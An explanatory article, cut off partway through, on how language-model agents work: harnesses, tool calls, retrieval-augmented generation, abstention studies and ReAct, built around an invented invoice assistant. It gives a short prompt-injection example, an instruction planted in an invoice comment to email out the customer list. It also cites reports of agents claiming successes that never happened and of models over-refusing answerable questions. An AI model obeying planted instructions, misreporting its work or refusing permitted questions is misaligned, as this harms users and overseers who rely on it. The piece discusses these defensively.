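# Retrieval-augmented generation, ReAct and Reflexion: how language-model agents combine reasoning, action and feedback

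## How a language model is connected to tools

A language-model agent is a system that works on a task by letting a language model look things up, take actions and respond to the results. The model only writes text, and ordinary software around it does everything else, from fetching a document to sending an email. Retrieval-augmented generation (2020), ReAct (2022) and Reflexion (2023) are three designs that have shaped how developers connect the model to this software. They differ mainly in what the software feeds back to the model and when, which also affects where a developer can put a safety check.

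### What a model can do alone

A language model continues text by generating one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each based on the tokens before it. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces its next output. It usually includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the conversation so far and any added documents. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats the model as a learned function from a context *c* to an output *y*. Such a function stores nothing between calls, so a chat assistant can refer back to the start of a conversation only because the program running it supplies the earlier messages again.

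The following sections use an invented example. A small firm has an office assistant built on a language model. An employee asks it to find the customer whose invoice is overdue and email them a reminder. The firm's accounts database lists a dozen unpaid invoices, but only one, owed by a customer called Marlow Joinery, is past its due date.

Suppose first that the assistant is a single call to a model. The context contains the employee's request and perhaps a line about helping the accounts department, but no invoices. The best the model can do is reply that it has no access to the records. It can also do worse by naming a plausible customer who owes nothing, and it might even claim that the reminder has been sent. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) describes this kind of failure, in which an agent meets an obstacle and reports a success that never happened.

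If the employee pasted the invoice list into the request, the model could compare the dates, pick out Marlow Joinery and draft a good reminder, but could not send it. *How tool use works*, a documentation page from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that a model can describe sending an email or updating a record, but only a tool can do either.

### The harness

A program called the harness connects the model to its tools. It builds the model's context, runs the actions that the model requests and returns the results as more text. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), expresses this relationship as an equation: agentic language model = language model + harness.

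The model requests an action by writing a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details it needs. The model needs a description of each available tool, so the developer writes a short one and the harness includes it in the context. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* notes that these descriptions count against the model's context limit and that developers pay for them as input. As a rough guideline, it suggests offering fewer than twenty functions at the start of a turn.

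Give the firm's assistant two tools, one that searches invoices and one that sends email, and the task goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the employee's request and the two tool descriptions.
2. The model writes a tool call asking for overdue invoices.
3. The harness queries the database and gets back one row, with Marlow Joinery's name, email address, amount owed and due date.
4. The harness calls the model again. The context now contains the request, the tool descriptions, the first tool call and the row.
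5. The model writes a second tool call, this time for the email tool, with Marlow's address and the text of a reminder.
6. The harness hands the message to the mail server and adds the word "sent" to the context.
7. On its third call the model writes an ordinary sentence telling the employee what has happened. The sentence contains no tool call, so the harness shows it to the employee and stops.

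The model does not interact directly with the database or the mail server. It receives their results only as text from the harness, and that text can be wrong. For example, the email function in one of OpenAI's code samples is a placeholder for developers to replace. It prints the message and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. A model connected to that sample could not tell from its context that the customer had received nothing.

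Working harnesses add a good deal to this loop. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes one that sets up the system prompt and tools, then repeatedly builds the context, calls the model, and routes the output either to a final answer or to a tool, whose result it collects. Before each new round, it checks whether the accumulated text has passed a size threshold. If so, it compacts the context, which generally means replacing older material with something shorter.

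Compaction can lose a detail that matters later, and some writers regard choosing what to keep as the harness's whole purpose. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness as a system for giving the model, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. This definition is better read as an aim than as a description, because a program that could always identify the relevant text would already have solved a large part of most tasks.

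The harness controls what the model sees and which tools it has, so changing the harness can change the agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same, as *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out in a discussion of coding agents. A safety or skill test of an agent therefore measures a particular model in a particular harness. Macedo similarly complains that current evaluations mostly score the model and harness together, without measuring the harness's own contribution.

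Macedo would reserve "harness" for systems with four features: a loop in which each step depends on earlier ones, tools that can alter something outside the model, active selection of what enters the context, and at least one control enforced independently of the model. This definition suits coding agents well, but it excludes a program that always retrieves, then generates, then formats, so basic retrieval-augmented generation would have no harness. All three designs can be compared under a broader definition, in which a harness is any ordinary program that builds the context, runs any tool calls and returns results.

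### Thoughts, actions and observations

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe an agent's work in notation borrowed from the study of decision-making. At step *t* the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. An observation is what comes back from outside the model, as text. The context at that step is the history so far:

$c_t = (o_1, a_1, ..., o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$

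The policy, written $π(a_t | c_t)$, gives the probability of each possible next action given the history $c_t$. In a language-model agent, the model serves as the policy.

In the invoice task, the employee's request is $o_1$, the invoice search is $a_1$ and the row about Marlow Joinery is $o_2$. When the model writes the email, its context is $c_2 = (o_1, a_1, o_2)$, plus the standing instructions and tool descriptions that the notation leaves out. If the harness had dropped $o_2$ to save space, the model would have to produce the email address with no record of it.

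The model may also write a thought, which is reasoning that is added to its own context and changes nothing outside it. Before the second tool call, it might write that only one invoice is past due and that the row already includes an address, so no further search is necessary. A thought returns no observation, so the next context is $(c_t, \text{thought})$. It can still matter a great deal, because the model chooses every later action with the thought in its context. A mistaken thought about which invoice is overdue could lead the model to send the reminder to the wrong customer, even though the database returned the right row.

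A trajectory is the full sequence of thoughts, actions and observations in one attempt at a task. Developers read it when an agent has gone wrong, and several of the safety controls use it.

### Three questions to ask of a design

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide first published in December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the order of steps, from agents, in which the model decides what to do next. The firm could build its assistant either way. In a workflow, the harness would always search for overdue invoices, ask the model to draft a reminder from the result and send the draft. This is predictable, and it works as long as the programmer has foreseen the cases. If the search returns two overdue customers, a workflow follows its code, which may not handle that case sensibly. An agent can search again, ask the employee which customer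 was meant, or pick one of the two and carry on. Anthropic warns that this autonomy brings higher costs and the potential for errors to compound, and says that a single model call with retrieval and a few examples is enough for many applications.

In the invoice task, feedback comes from a database and a mail server, neither of which depends on the model's opinion. In other tasks it may come from a software test, a reference answer, or a second model that comments on the first one's work. Some of these sources are more reliable than others, and even a reliable one may cover less than the user wanted to know. The mail server's "sent" status shows that the message left, but not whether Marlow Joinery was the right recipient, or whether Marlow had paid that morning and the payment was not yet in the database.

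Feedback may inform one answer, one attempt of many steps, or several successive attempts. The row about Marlow stays in the context while the task is running, unless the harness removes it when compacting the context. If the employee makes the same request next week, the model starts without it. To carry anything over, the harness has to store some text and add it to the later context. A note that Marlow's usual address bounces would save the assistant a failed email, but a note with the wrong replacement address would do harm for as long as it was kept. It therefore matters more who checked the feedback when it will be kept for longer.

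### Where a control can go

The email tool call that the model writes at step 5 is text, and it has no effect on Marlow Joinery until the harness acts on it at step 6. Before then, the harness can check the call against a rule, hold it for a person to review, or discard it. This makes the gap between the two steps a control point, a place in a design where a developer can insert a check, a limit or a human decision.

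In the invoice task, the harness can restrict the search to records that this employee has permission to see, remove bank details from the row before the model receives it, refuse emails to unknown addresses, and stop the attempt after, say, ten tool calls. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports similar guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud business AWS, Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, and three AWS colleagues. They regard the most important pattern for securing agents as "default-deny", in which the harness refuses any tool call that a policy has not explicitly allowed. They also recommend sending high-impact actions to a person, however confident the system is.

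The same guidance says that "the model is never the control". A line in the system prompt telling the assistant not to email strangers may well make such emails rarer, but it is only part of the context, and other text there can outweigh it. Macedo counts a mechanism as a control only if it works whether or not the model cooperates. By this test, a cap on the number of tool calls is a control, but a log entry is not, because recording an action does not change what happens next.

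A control that passes the test may still be insufficient. A check on the email tool has access to the recipient and the wording. If it only requires recipients to appear in the firm's customer file, it will block an email to a stranger but allow a reminder to a customer who owes nothing. To catch the mistaken reminder, the harness would have to compare the recipient with the database row or ask the employee. Asking every time would cancel much of the effort the assistant was supposed to save. Macedo notes the same trade-off in Cline, a coding agent that is slower but safer because it asks for approval before sensitive actions.

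The firm's own harness also has less control than the seven steps suggest in two places. First, some tools, such as Anthropic's web search and code execution, run on the model provider's computers. The work is usually finished before the developer's program sees the response, so only Anthropic can check the tool call before it runs. Second, the final answer is not a tool call. The harness can check a sentence saying that Marlow Joinery is overdue before showing it to an employee, but it can't control what the employee does afterwards, such as calling Marlow.

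### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places instructions in untrusted text (text in the context that neither the user nor the developer wrote), and the model follows them as if they came from its user. This is possible because the model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of tokens, with no enforced boundary between them.

Suppose Marlow Joinery can fill in a comments field on its invoices, and someone there types an instruction to email Marlow the firm's full customer list. The comment comes back with the database row at step 3. The firm considers it data, but *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably prioritize instructions by source. The problem is harder in a loop, where each observation can bring in new untrusted text before the next action. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may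 be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the weakness. He advises developers to rely more on ordinary safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. The firm could restrict who the assistant can email, but that would help little here because Marlow is a real customer with its address on file. The harness would also need to limit which records the assistant can read or what it can put in an email.

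## Retrieval-augmented generation: the 2020 model and what the name covers now

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model documents to read before it answers. In the basic form, the harness searches once, using the user's question, and the model answers with the results in its context. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They trained the search component and the language model together, so that each adapted to the other. Most systems called RAG today skip this joint training and paste results from an existing search component into an existing model's prompt.

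### A retriever and a generator

A language model's parameters, the numbers set during training, hold a good deal of factual knowledge, but those facts are hard to look up or correct. Lewis and colleagues therefore added a separate store of ordinary text, a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever searches these passages, and a generator writes the answer.

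The retriever contains two neural networks, both versions of an earlier language model called BERT. The document encoder turns each passage into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the 21 million vectors make up the index. The query encoder turns the question into a vector of the same length. The retriever scores a passage by taking the inner product of the two vectors, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The encoders had already been trained so that a passage tends to score highly for questions whose answers it contains, even if the passage and question share few words.

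The retriever then converts the scores into weights:

$p_\eta(z|x) \propto \exp(d(z)^\top q(x))$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is a passage, $q(x)$ and $d(z)$ are their vectors, and $\eta$ stands for the retriever's parameters. The exponential makes every weight positive, and $\propto$ means the retriever scales the weights to add up to one. A passage that scores 0.4 higher than another gets about one and a half times its weight. The retriever keeps only the $k$ passages with the highest scores, and $k$ was 5 or 10 in training.

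The generator is BART-large, a model with about 400 million parameters. Its input is the question joined to a single passage, so with five passages it processes the question five times and produces five sets of probabilities for the answer. Lewis and colleagues tried two ways of merging them.

### Merging the passages

The RAG-Sequence formula assumes that one passage is responsible for the whole answer:

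$p_{\text{Sequence}}(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x) \prod_{i=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$

RAG-Token allows a different passage for each token:

$p_{\text{Token}}(y|x) \approx \prod_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y_i \mid x, z, y_{1:i-1})$

In both formulas, $y$ is the answer, $N$ is its length in tokens, $y_i$ is its $i$-th token and $y_{1:i-1}$ are the tokens before it. The term beginning with $p_\theta$ is the probability that the generator, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next token given the question, passage $z$ and the answer so far. The sign $\prod$ multiplies over the tokens, and $\sum$ adds over the retrieved passages. Both formulas are approximate because they ignore passages outside the top $k$.

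Suppose an employee of the small firm asks which customer is overdue and how much that customer owes. For simplicity, treat the right answer as two tokens, "Marlow" and "£840". The retriever returns two documents. The first, with a weight of 0.6, is a list of customers to chase, which has names but no amounts. The second, with a weight of 0.4, is a ledger page, which has amounts beside account numbers. With the list, the generator assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Marlow" and 0.1 to "£840". With the ledger, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9.

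- RAG-Sequence: 0.6 × (0.9 × 0.1) + 0.4 × (0.2 × 0.9) = 0.054 + 0.072 = 0.126
- RAG-Token: (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) × (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.62 × 0.42 = 0.260

Multiplying out the brackets in the second calculation gives four terms, one for each way of assigning a document to each token. The largest is (0.6 × 0.9) × (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.194, which takes the name from the list and the amount from the ledger. RAG-Sequence has no such term because each of its terms uses one document for the whole answer. Here, one of the two tokens has a low probability whichever document is used.

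The same freedom can also make a wrong mixture more likely, such as Marlow's name with another customer's debt. RAG-Sequence was slightly ahead on one of the main question-answering tests, while RAG-Token did better at writing clues for the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where a clue often combines two facts.

One clue about Ernest Hemingway shows how RAG-Token mixes passages. The passage that mentioned *The Sun Also Rises* had the most influence when the model began that title, and a different passage had the most influence when it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, no passage had much more influence than the others. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the generator, BART, could complete the titles from its own parameters, and it did so when they gave it the opening words without any passages. Even an answer that is well supported by the retrieved passages can therefore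 come partly from the generator's parameters.

### Feedback in training, none at run time

The training data consist of pairs of a question $x_j$ and its correct answer $y_j$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss $-\log p(y_j|x_j)$ for each pair, which is small when the system gives the correct answer a high probability. Nobody has to label which passage the retriever should have found.

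The invoice example shows how training corrects the retriever. Under RAG-Sequence, the ledger supplied 0.072 of the correct answer's total probability of 0.126, or 57%, although its weight was only 40%. A training step would therefore change the query encoder so that the ledger scores higher on this question and the list scores lower. It would also adjust the generator to make the correct answer more probable given each document.

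The document encoder and the index stay fixed during training. If the encoder changed, the 21 million stored vectors would go out of date and need recomputing. REALM, an earlier system, recomputed its vectors periodically, but Lewis and colleagues got strong results without doing so.

The retriever, however, started from Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), an earlier system trained using labelled passages for two of the question sets in the experiments. Joint training also failed on some tasks, such as writing stories, where the retriever fetched the same documents whatever the input and the generator learned to ignore them. A story may need few facts, and Lewis and colleagues suggest that its length may also weaken the training signal that reaches the retriever.

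The system gets feedback only in training, from the correct answer. In use, it searches once and answers, without checking the answer or searching again if the passages were poor. Lewis and colleagues also tested an empty "null document" that the system could give weight to when a search found nothing useful. It did not improve the results, so they left it out. The retriever therefore always returns $k$ passages, and their weights add up to one even if none of them is useful.

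### Results from 2020

Natural Questions is a set of questions with short answers in Wikipedia. On its test set, 44.5% of RAG-Sequence's answers exactly matched a reference answer. The best earlier retrieval system in the comparison, DPR, scored 41.5%. The best model without retrieval scored 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters against RAG's 626 million. On TriviaQA's standard test set of trivia questions, however, DPR scored higher than RAG-Sequence, 57.9% to 56.8%.

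To test how much the retriever's training mattered, Lewis and colleagues froze the query encoder in one version and trained only the generator. In another, they replaced the retriever with BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the question. They compared the versions on development data, so the full model's scores differ slightly from those above.

| Retriever | Natural Questions, RAG-Sequence (%) | Natural Questions, RAG-Token (%) | FEVER (%) |
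|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the generator | 44.0 | 43.5 | 74.5 |
| Frozen | 41.2 | 37.8 | 72.9 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 31.8 | 29.7 | 75.1 |

Joint training raised RAG-Sequence's score on Natural Questions by 2.8 points and RAG-Token's by 5.7. Keyword search did far worse than the trained retriever on these questions but slightly better on FEVER, which tests whether a system can judge if Wikipedia supports a claim. Lewis and colleagues suggest this is because FEVER's claims centre on named people and things, which suits word matching.

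When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a Natural Questions item, RAG still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. A system that can only copy answers from passages would have scored zero. Lewis and colleagues rightly present this as an advantage of generating answers, but the other 88.2% of RAG's answers in these cases did not match the reference, and the system had not been trained to decline to answer.

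### An index that people can read and edit

Lewis and colleagues also tested whether replacing the index would update the system's answers. They listed 82 world leadership positions whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, built an index from a copy of Wikipedia from each date, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?"

| Index | Correct for 2016 leaders | Correct for 2018 leaders |
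|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 70% | 4% |
| December 2018 | 12% | 68% |

The parameters were the same throughout, so the difference came from the index. A model without retrieval would have needed more training to learn the new names.

Because the index stores plain text, Lewis and colleagues call it "human-readable" and "human-writable". If an office assistant used such an index, an employee could open the passages retrieved for an answer, find an invoice with the wrong due date and correct the date. The document encoder would have to re-encode the corrected passage, but the model would not need retraining.

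The claim holds more for the passages than for the search. A person can read the passages the retriever returned, but the vectors used to rank them are long lists of numbers. Reading a passage also does not prove that the generator used it, as the Hemingway titles show. The swap worked because the system largely followed whichever index it had, including the outdated one. It would presumably follow a tampered document too, which is a safety problem for any RAG system that takes documents from outsiders.

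### What the name covers now

*Characterising and Analysing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Techniques* (Igbekele and Daramola, 2026) describes RAG as a way to give a model current knowledge without necessarily retraining it. It lists "retrieve-then-generate", which feeds retrieved documents to a generator, and "end-to-end RAG" as separate types, so the 2020 model is now one type of RAG. Google's *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives a similarly broad description, in which the model receives a context that may draw on public web pages, private documents or knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts).

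The shift probably had practical causes. Joint training needs access to the generator's parameters, and companies offer many of the strongest models only through an interface that accepts and returns text. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that customers of such a model may be able to supply training data but cannot choose the training objective. Newer models are also much better at using text in their context without special training. Lewis and colleagues had already joined each passage to the question before giving it to BART, so developers could keep that step without the rest of the method.

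*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical pipeline in its experiments. For one set of questions, a ready-made retriever returned five passages from Wikipedia. The researchers put the question and all five passages into a prompt template that told the model to answer using only the search results, some of which might be irrelevant.

This arrangement drops the joint training, so the generator's errors no longer train the retriever. The retriever's scores still determine which passages enter the prompt, but the model doesn't receive the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so it has to work out how much to rely on each passage. REPLUG, a method that Joren and colleagues also tried, keeps part of the 2020 approach by running the model once for each document and combining the output probabilities.

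Putting all the retrieved documents into one prompt lets the model connect facts across them, which neither 2020 formula does. Suppose a list of customers to chase gives Marlow Joinery's account number as 117, and the ledger shows that account 117 owes £840. A model that reads both documents together can connect them by the account number. In the 2020 design, the generator reads each document separately. RAG-Token can mix the probabilities from the two readings, but neither reading includes both facts.

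The drawback of putting all the retrieved passages in one prompt is that the model reads poor ones alongside good ones. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that retrieving more passages made the prompt more likely to contain the right one, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number and then fell. RAG-Sequence, by contrast, kept improving on open-domain questions as Lewis and colleagues retrieved more documents. This is probably because it read each document separately and gave each extra one a small weight, so a bad one could do little damage to the rest.

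### How often the answers are wrong

A wrong answer can occur because the retriever failed to find the necessary information or because the model misused the retrieved passages. To separate these cases, Joren and colleagues define a question's context as sufficient if the passages support a plausible answer, even if that answer is false. For example, a list that wrongly names a customer as overdue is sufficient because it supports a definite answer. When the context is insufficient, the model should normally abstain, which means responding that the answer cannot be determined.

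On a set of difficult, hand-labelled questions, five models from 2024 gave wrong answers 3.2% to 25.4% of the time when the passages were sufficient, and 15.4% to 40.4% of the time when they were insufficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest error rate with sufficient passages, at 3.2%, but its error rate rose to 36.5% with insufficient passages. These percentages are rough because they are based on only 63 questions with sufficient passages and 52 with insufficient ones.

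Retrieval also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without any passages and on 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Part of the drop is intended, since the passages let the models answer more questions. Joren and colleagues suspect that any related text also makes a model more confident, even if the text does not contain the answer.

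More recent tests show the same bias towards answering. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, gave models each question twice, once with a passage sufficient to answer it and once with the key information changed so that the passage no longer supported an answer. They tested 39 open-weight models (which anyone can download), counting reasoning and non-reasoning modes separately. Gemma 4 31B answered 23% of the questions it should have declined and declined 7% of those it should have answered. The figures for Llama 3.3 70B were 33% and 8%.

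Letting a model reason before it answers did not reliably reduce unsupported answers. The reasoning mode raised their share from 28% to 57% in Qwen3.6-27B but lowered it from 32% to 17% in the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

An unsupported answer can still be correct, because the model may know the fact from its training. In the larger experiments by Joren and colleagues, leading models answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the passages were insufficient, helped by prior knowledge and by questions that were easy to guess. Prior knowledge can help with questions about world leaders, but the firm's invoices were presumably never in any model's training data, so an unsupported answer about them is a guess.

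Commercial products differ widely in how often they answer questions that their documents don't cover. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compares several products on such questions and on ordinary ones. About 2% of the answers to ordinary questions were wrong. When the answer was missing from the documents, Gemini's product still gave one in 53 of 54 trials, compared with 12 for OpenAI's and 9 for CustomGPT.ai's. The paper attributes most of the risk to the vendor's setting for when to decline, and less to errors the model makes when it has good evidence.

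Error rates for whole systems depend heavily on what counts as an error. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems on European data-protection law and a national civil code. Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support. GPT-5 with keyword search had the lowest rate on the civil code (8.3%) and one of the lowest on data protection (20.1%). Its data-protection answers made about 18 claims each on average, which made it more likely that at least one would be faulty.

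When Das and colleagues looked at GPT-5 with a vector-based retriever instead, the data-protection figure was 36.2%, but fewer answers contained an outright contradiction (5.3% against 10.7%). Their figures do not show how often the passages were adequate. *Legal RAG Bench* (2026) counts retrieval failures and reasoning failures separately from hallucinations, and reports hallucination rates of 5.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 11.3% for GPT-5.2.

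### Getting the model to decline

Telling a model to decline when the documents lack the answer does not reliably stop it from answering. When Chen and colleagues gave this instruction to 12 open-weight models, the models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages, and also refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient ones. However, *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites work by Setiawan in which an explicit instruction to abstain worked well on small models when evidence was missing, but not when the evidence was misleading.

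The difference may arise because many of the test passages used by Chen and colleagues are related to the question but don't answer it. For a question about when the director of the film *Parasite* was born, one passage names the director and another mentions an award, but neither gives a birth date. A model is probably more likely to detect that a passage is about the wrong subject than that it lacks one fact.

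Models can also refuse too often. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) altered answerable questions and passages to introduce faults such as contradictions, and required the model to name the correct reason for refusing. The best model did this for 73.0% of the faulty items with a single document and 47.4% with several. GPT-4o missed very few faulty items in the single-document test because it refused so often, including on more than 60% of the answerable items. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly abstained on 25.9% of answerable questions, compared with 6.5% for GPT-5 and 4.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

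Training a model to abstain involves the same trade-off. Zhang and colleagues found that more training examples with answers led to more unsupported answers, and more examples of abstaining led to more needless refusals. Joren and colleagues trained a small Mistral model on examples in which 20% of the answers were "I don't know". After this training, it abstained about 2% of the time on one set of questions, down from 11.8%.

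A developer can instead put a check between retrieval and generation. RINSE, a scorer built by Chen and colleagues, reads the question and the retrieved passages. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same item, it scores the sufficient one higher 83.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It takes about 37 milliseconds. A harness could respond to a low score by searching again or by stopping and reporting that the documents don't contain the answer. The check doesn't depend on the generator's behavior, but it is far from reliable, and its accuracy falls to 68.4% on its weakest dataset.

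The developer also has to choose the score below which the system withholds an answer. A strict threshold would discard some of the answers that models get right despite insufficient passages, so Joren and colleagues combine a sufficiency check with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. Among the answers given, their method raised the share that were correct by 2% to 10%.

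### The invoice task

Suppose the firm builds its office assistant as a retrieve-then-prompt system. Each night a program turns the firm's invoices into passages and adds them to an index. In the morning, the employee asks the assistant to draft a reminder to the overdue customer. The harness searches the index with this request, copies the top five passages into the prompt and calls the model once. If Marlow Joinery's invoice is among the five and the model has today's date, it can identify Marlow as the overdue customer and draft the reminder.

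The search could easily go wrong. An invoice contains a due date but probably not the word "overdue", and the retriever compares vectors for similarity, not dates. All twelve unpaid invoices would have similar vectors, so the top five might not include Marlow's. The model would then have five real invoices from customers who are not late, and the tests above suggest that it might well pick one of them. A database query that filters by date would avoid this mistake. Putting all twelve invoices in the prompt might also avoid it, which would be practical here but not for a firm with thousands.

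A single search also fails when one lookup depends on the result of another. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a user who asks for the specifications of the server in a certain project. The search finds a project document that contains only the server's ID, and the system does not then look up that ID elsewhere. The firm would have the same problem if it kept Marlow's email address in a separate customer file. Later systems avoid this problem by letting the model decide when to search again.

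The assistant cannot send the email, even with the right invoice and address, because it has no email tool in this design. A wrong name therefore does no harm until the employee acts on it, and the employee can check the invoice and recipient before sending anything.

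## ReAct: alternating written reasoning with actions

ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", prompts a language model to write its reasoning between actions. The model notes what it needs, takes an action such as a search, reads the result and decides what to do next. A ReAct agent can therefore use the results of one search to choose the next, unlike a system that searches only once.

Yao and colleagues introduced ReAct in 2022 and tested it on question answering, fact-checking, household tasks and online shopping. In all four, it beat agents that acted without written reasoning. Other researchers have since disputed whether the reasoning was responsible.

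### Thoughts as actions

An agent normally chooses from a set of actions, $A$, that do something outside the model, such as searching Wikipedia or opening a drawer. ReAct adds the set of all possible text, $L$:

$\hat{A} = A \cup L$

At each step, the model can either act on its external environment, such as a website or a database, or write a thought, which changes only the context. Any benefit from a thought comes from letting the model work something out before it commits to an action. The thought must come first because only text that precedes an action can influence it, as *GPTNT* (2026) explains when discussing an agent's output format.

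Because $L$ is unlimited, an agent that learned only by trial and error would rarely come across a useful thought. Yao and colleagues started instead with PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters that could already produce human-like writing and reasoning. They solved a few sample tasks by hand, typed out their thoughts alongside their actions, and put these trajectories in the prompt for the model to imitate, without training it further.

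### A question that takes several searches

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In the ReAct experiments, the model received only the question and had three actions:

- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that name, or suggests five similar names if there is no such page.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
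- finish[answer] submits an answer and ends the attempt.

One of the worked examples in the prompt asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. (An orogeny is an episode of mountain building.) It goes as follows:

1. The first thought sets out a plan, which is to find the area and then its elevation. The action is search[Colorado orogeny], which returns an introduction that does not mention an eastern sector.
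2. The second thought notes the gap. The action is lookup[eastern sector], which returns a sentence saying that the sector extends into the High Plains.
3. The third thought makes the High Plains the next thing to search for. The action is search[High Plains], but the result says only that the name refers to one of two regions.
4. The fourth thought picks the American region. The action is search[High Plains (United States)], which returns a passage giving elevations from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet.
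5. The fifth thought states the answer, and finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft] submits it.

The question does not mention the High Plains, so a single search based on its wording might well miss the page with the answer. The third search also fails, and the agent recovers by making the name more specific.

These tools are much weaker than the trained retriever that Lewis and colleagues used in 2020, because they mostly find a page by its exact name. Yao and colleagues chose them to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model reason about what to look for.

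### The invoice task

Suppose the small firm builds its office assistant as a ReAct agent and keeps customers' names and email addresses in a separate file from the invoices. An attempt to remind the overdue customer might go like this:

| Thought | Action | Observation | What the observation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the overdue invoice, then the customer's address. | Search invoices for "overdue" | No results | The agent needs another way to identify late invoices. |
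| Invoices have due dates, so search by date. | Search for unpaid invoices due before today | One invoice, for £840, on account 117 | The agent has the account and the amount, but no name or address. |
| The customer file should have the rest. | Look up account 117 | Marlow Joinery, with an email address | The agent can write and address the reminder. |
| The reminder can go out now. | Email the reminder to Marlow Joinery | "Sent" | The agent can report back and stop. |

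An assistant that searched only once would have stopped after the first row. The ReAct agent can recover, but the attempt takes five calls to the model, including one for the final report, and the context grows with each call. Recovery also depends on the second thought. If the model had taken "no results" to mean that nobody was overdue, it could have told the employee so and finished.

The table has a thought before every action, a pattern Yao and colleagues call dense reasoning. They used it for question answering and fact-checking, which mostly involve deciding what to look up. For longer tasks, they used sparse thoughts and let the model decide when to write one. A sparse version of the invoice attempt might keep only the first two thoughts, which set the plan and then change it, because the last two add little to the observations.

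### Results on questions and claims

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and on FEVER, the claim-checking test that Lewis and colleagues had also used, where the possible verdicts are "supports", "refutes" and "not enough info". They made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of the worked examples in the ReAct prompts. Deleting the thoughts gave an agent that only acts, while deleting the actions and observations gave chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons from what it already knows before answering.

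| Method, with PaLM-540B | HotpotQA, exact matches (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning alone, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| The vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised systems | 67.5 | 89.5 |

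ReAct did better than acting alone on both FEVER and HotpotQA. On FEVER, it also beat reasoning alone by 4.6 points. Yao and colleagues suggest that supported and refuted claims may differ only slightly, so checking the source helps. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than both reasoning alone and asking for the answer directly, probably in part because its search tools were weak.

The best prompted results came from combining searches with the model's own knowledge. One combination ran ReAct first. If ReAct had no answer after seven steps on HotpotQA, or five on FEVER, the system sampled several chains of reasoning without searches and took the most common answer. The other combination took this vote first and ran ReAct if no answer won at least half of the votes. The combinations needed only three to five samples to match the results of a 21-sample vote used alone.

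All the prompted methods scored far below the best supervised systems, which researchers had trained specifically for these tasks.

To find out why ReAct trailed reasoning alone on HotpotQA, Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories, 50 with correct answers and 50 with incorrect answers from each method. They sorted the failures by cause:

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Reasoning alone |
|---|---|---|
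| Invented facts or reasoning | 0% | 56% |
| Faulty reasoning, including loops | 47% | 16% |
| Search found nothing useful | 23% | not applicable |
| Right answer, but not an exact match | 29% | 28% |

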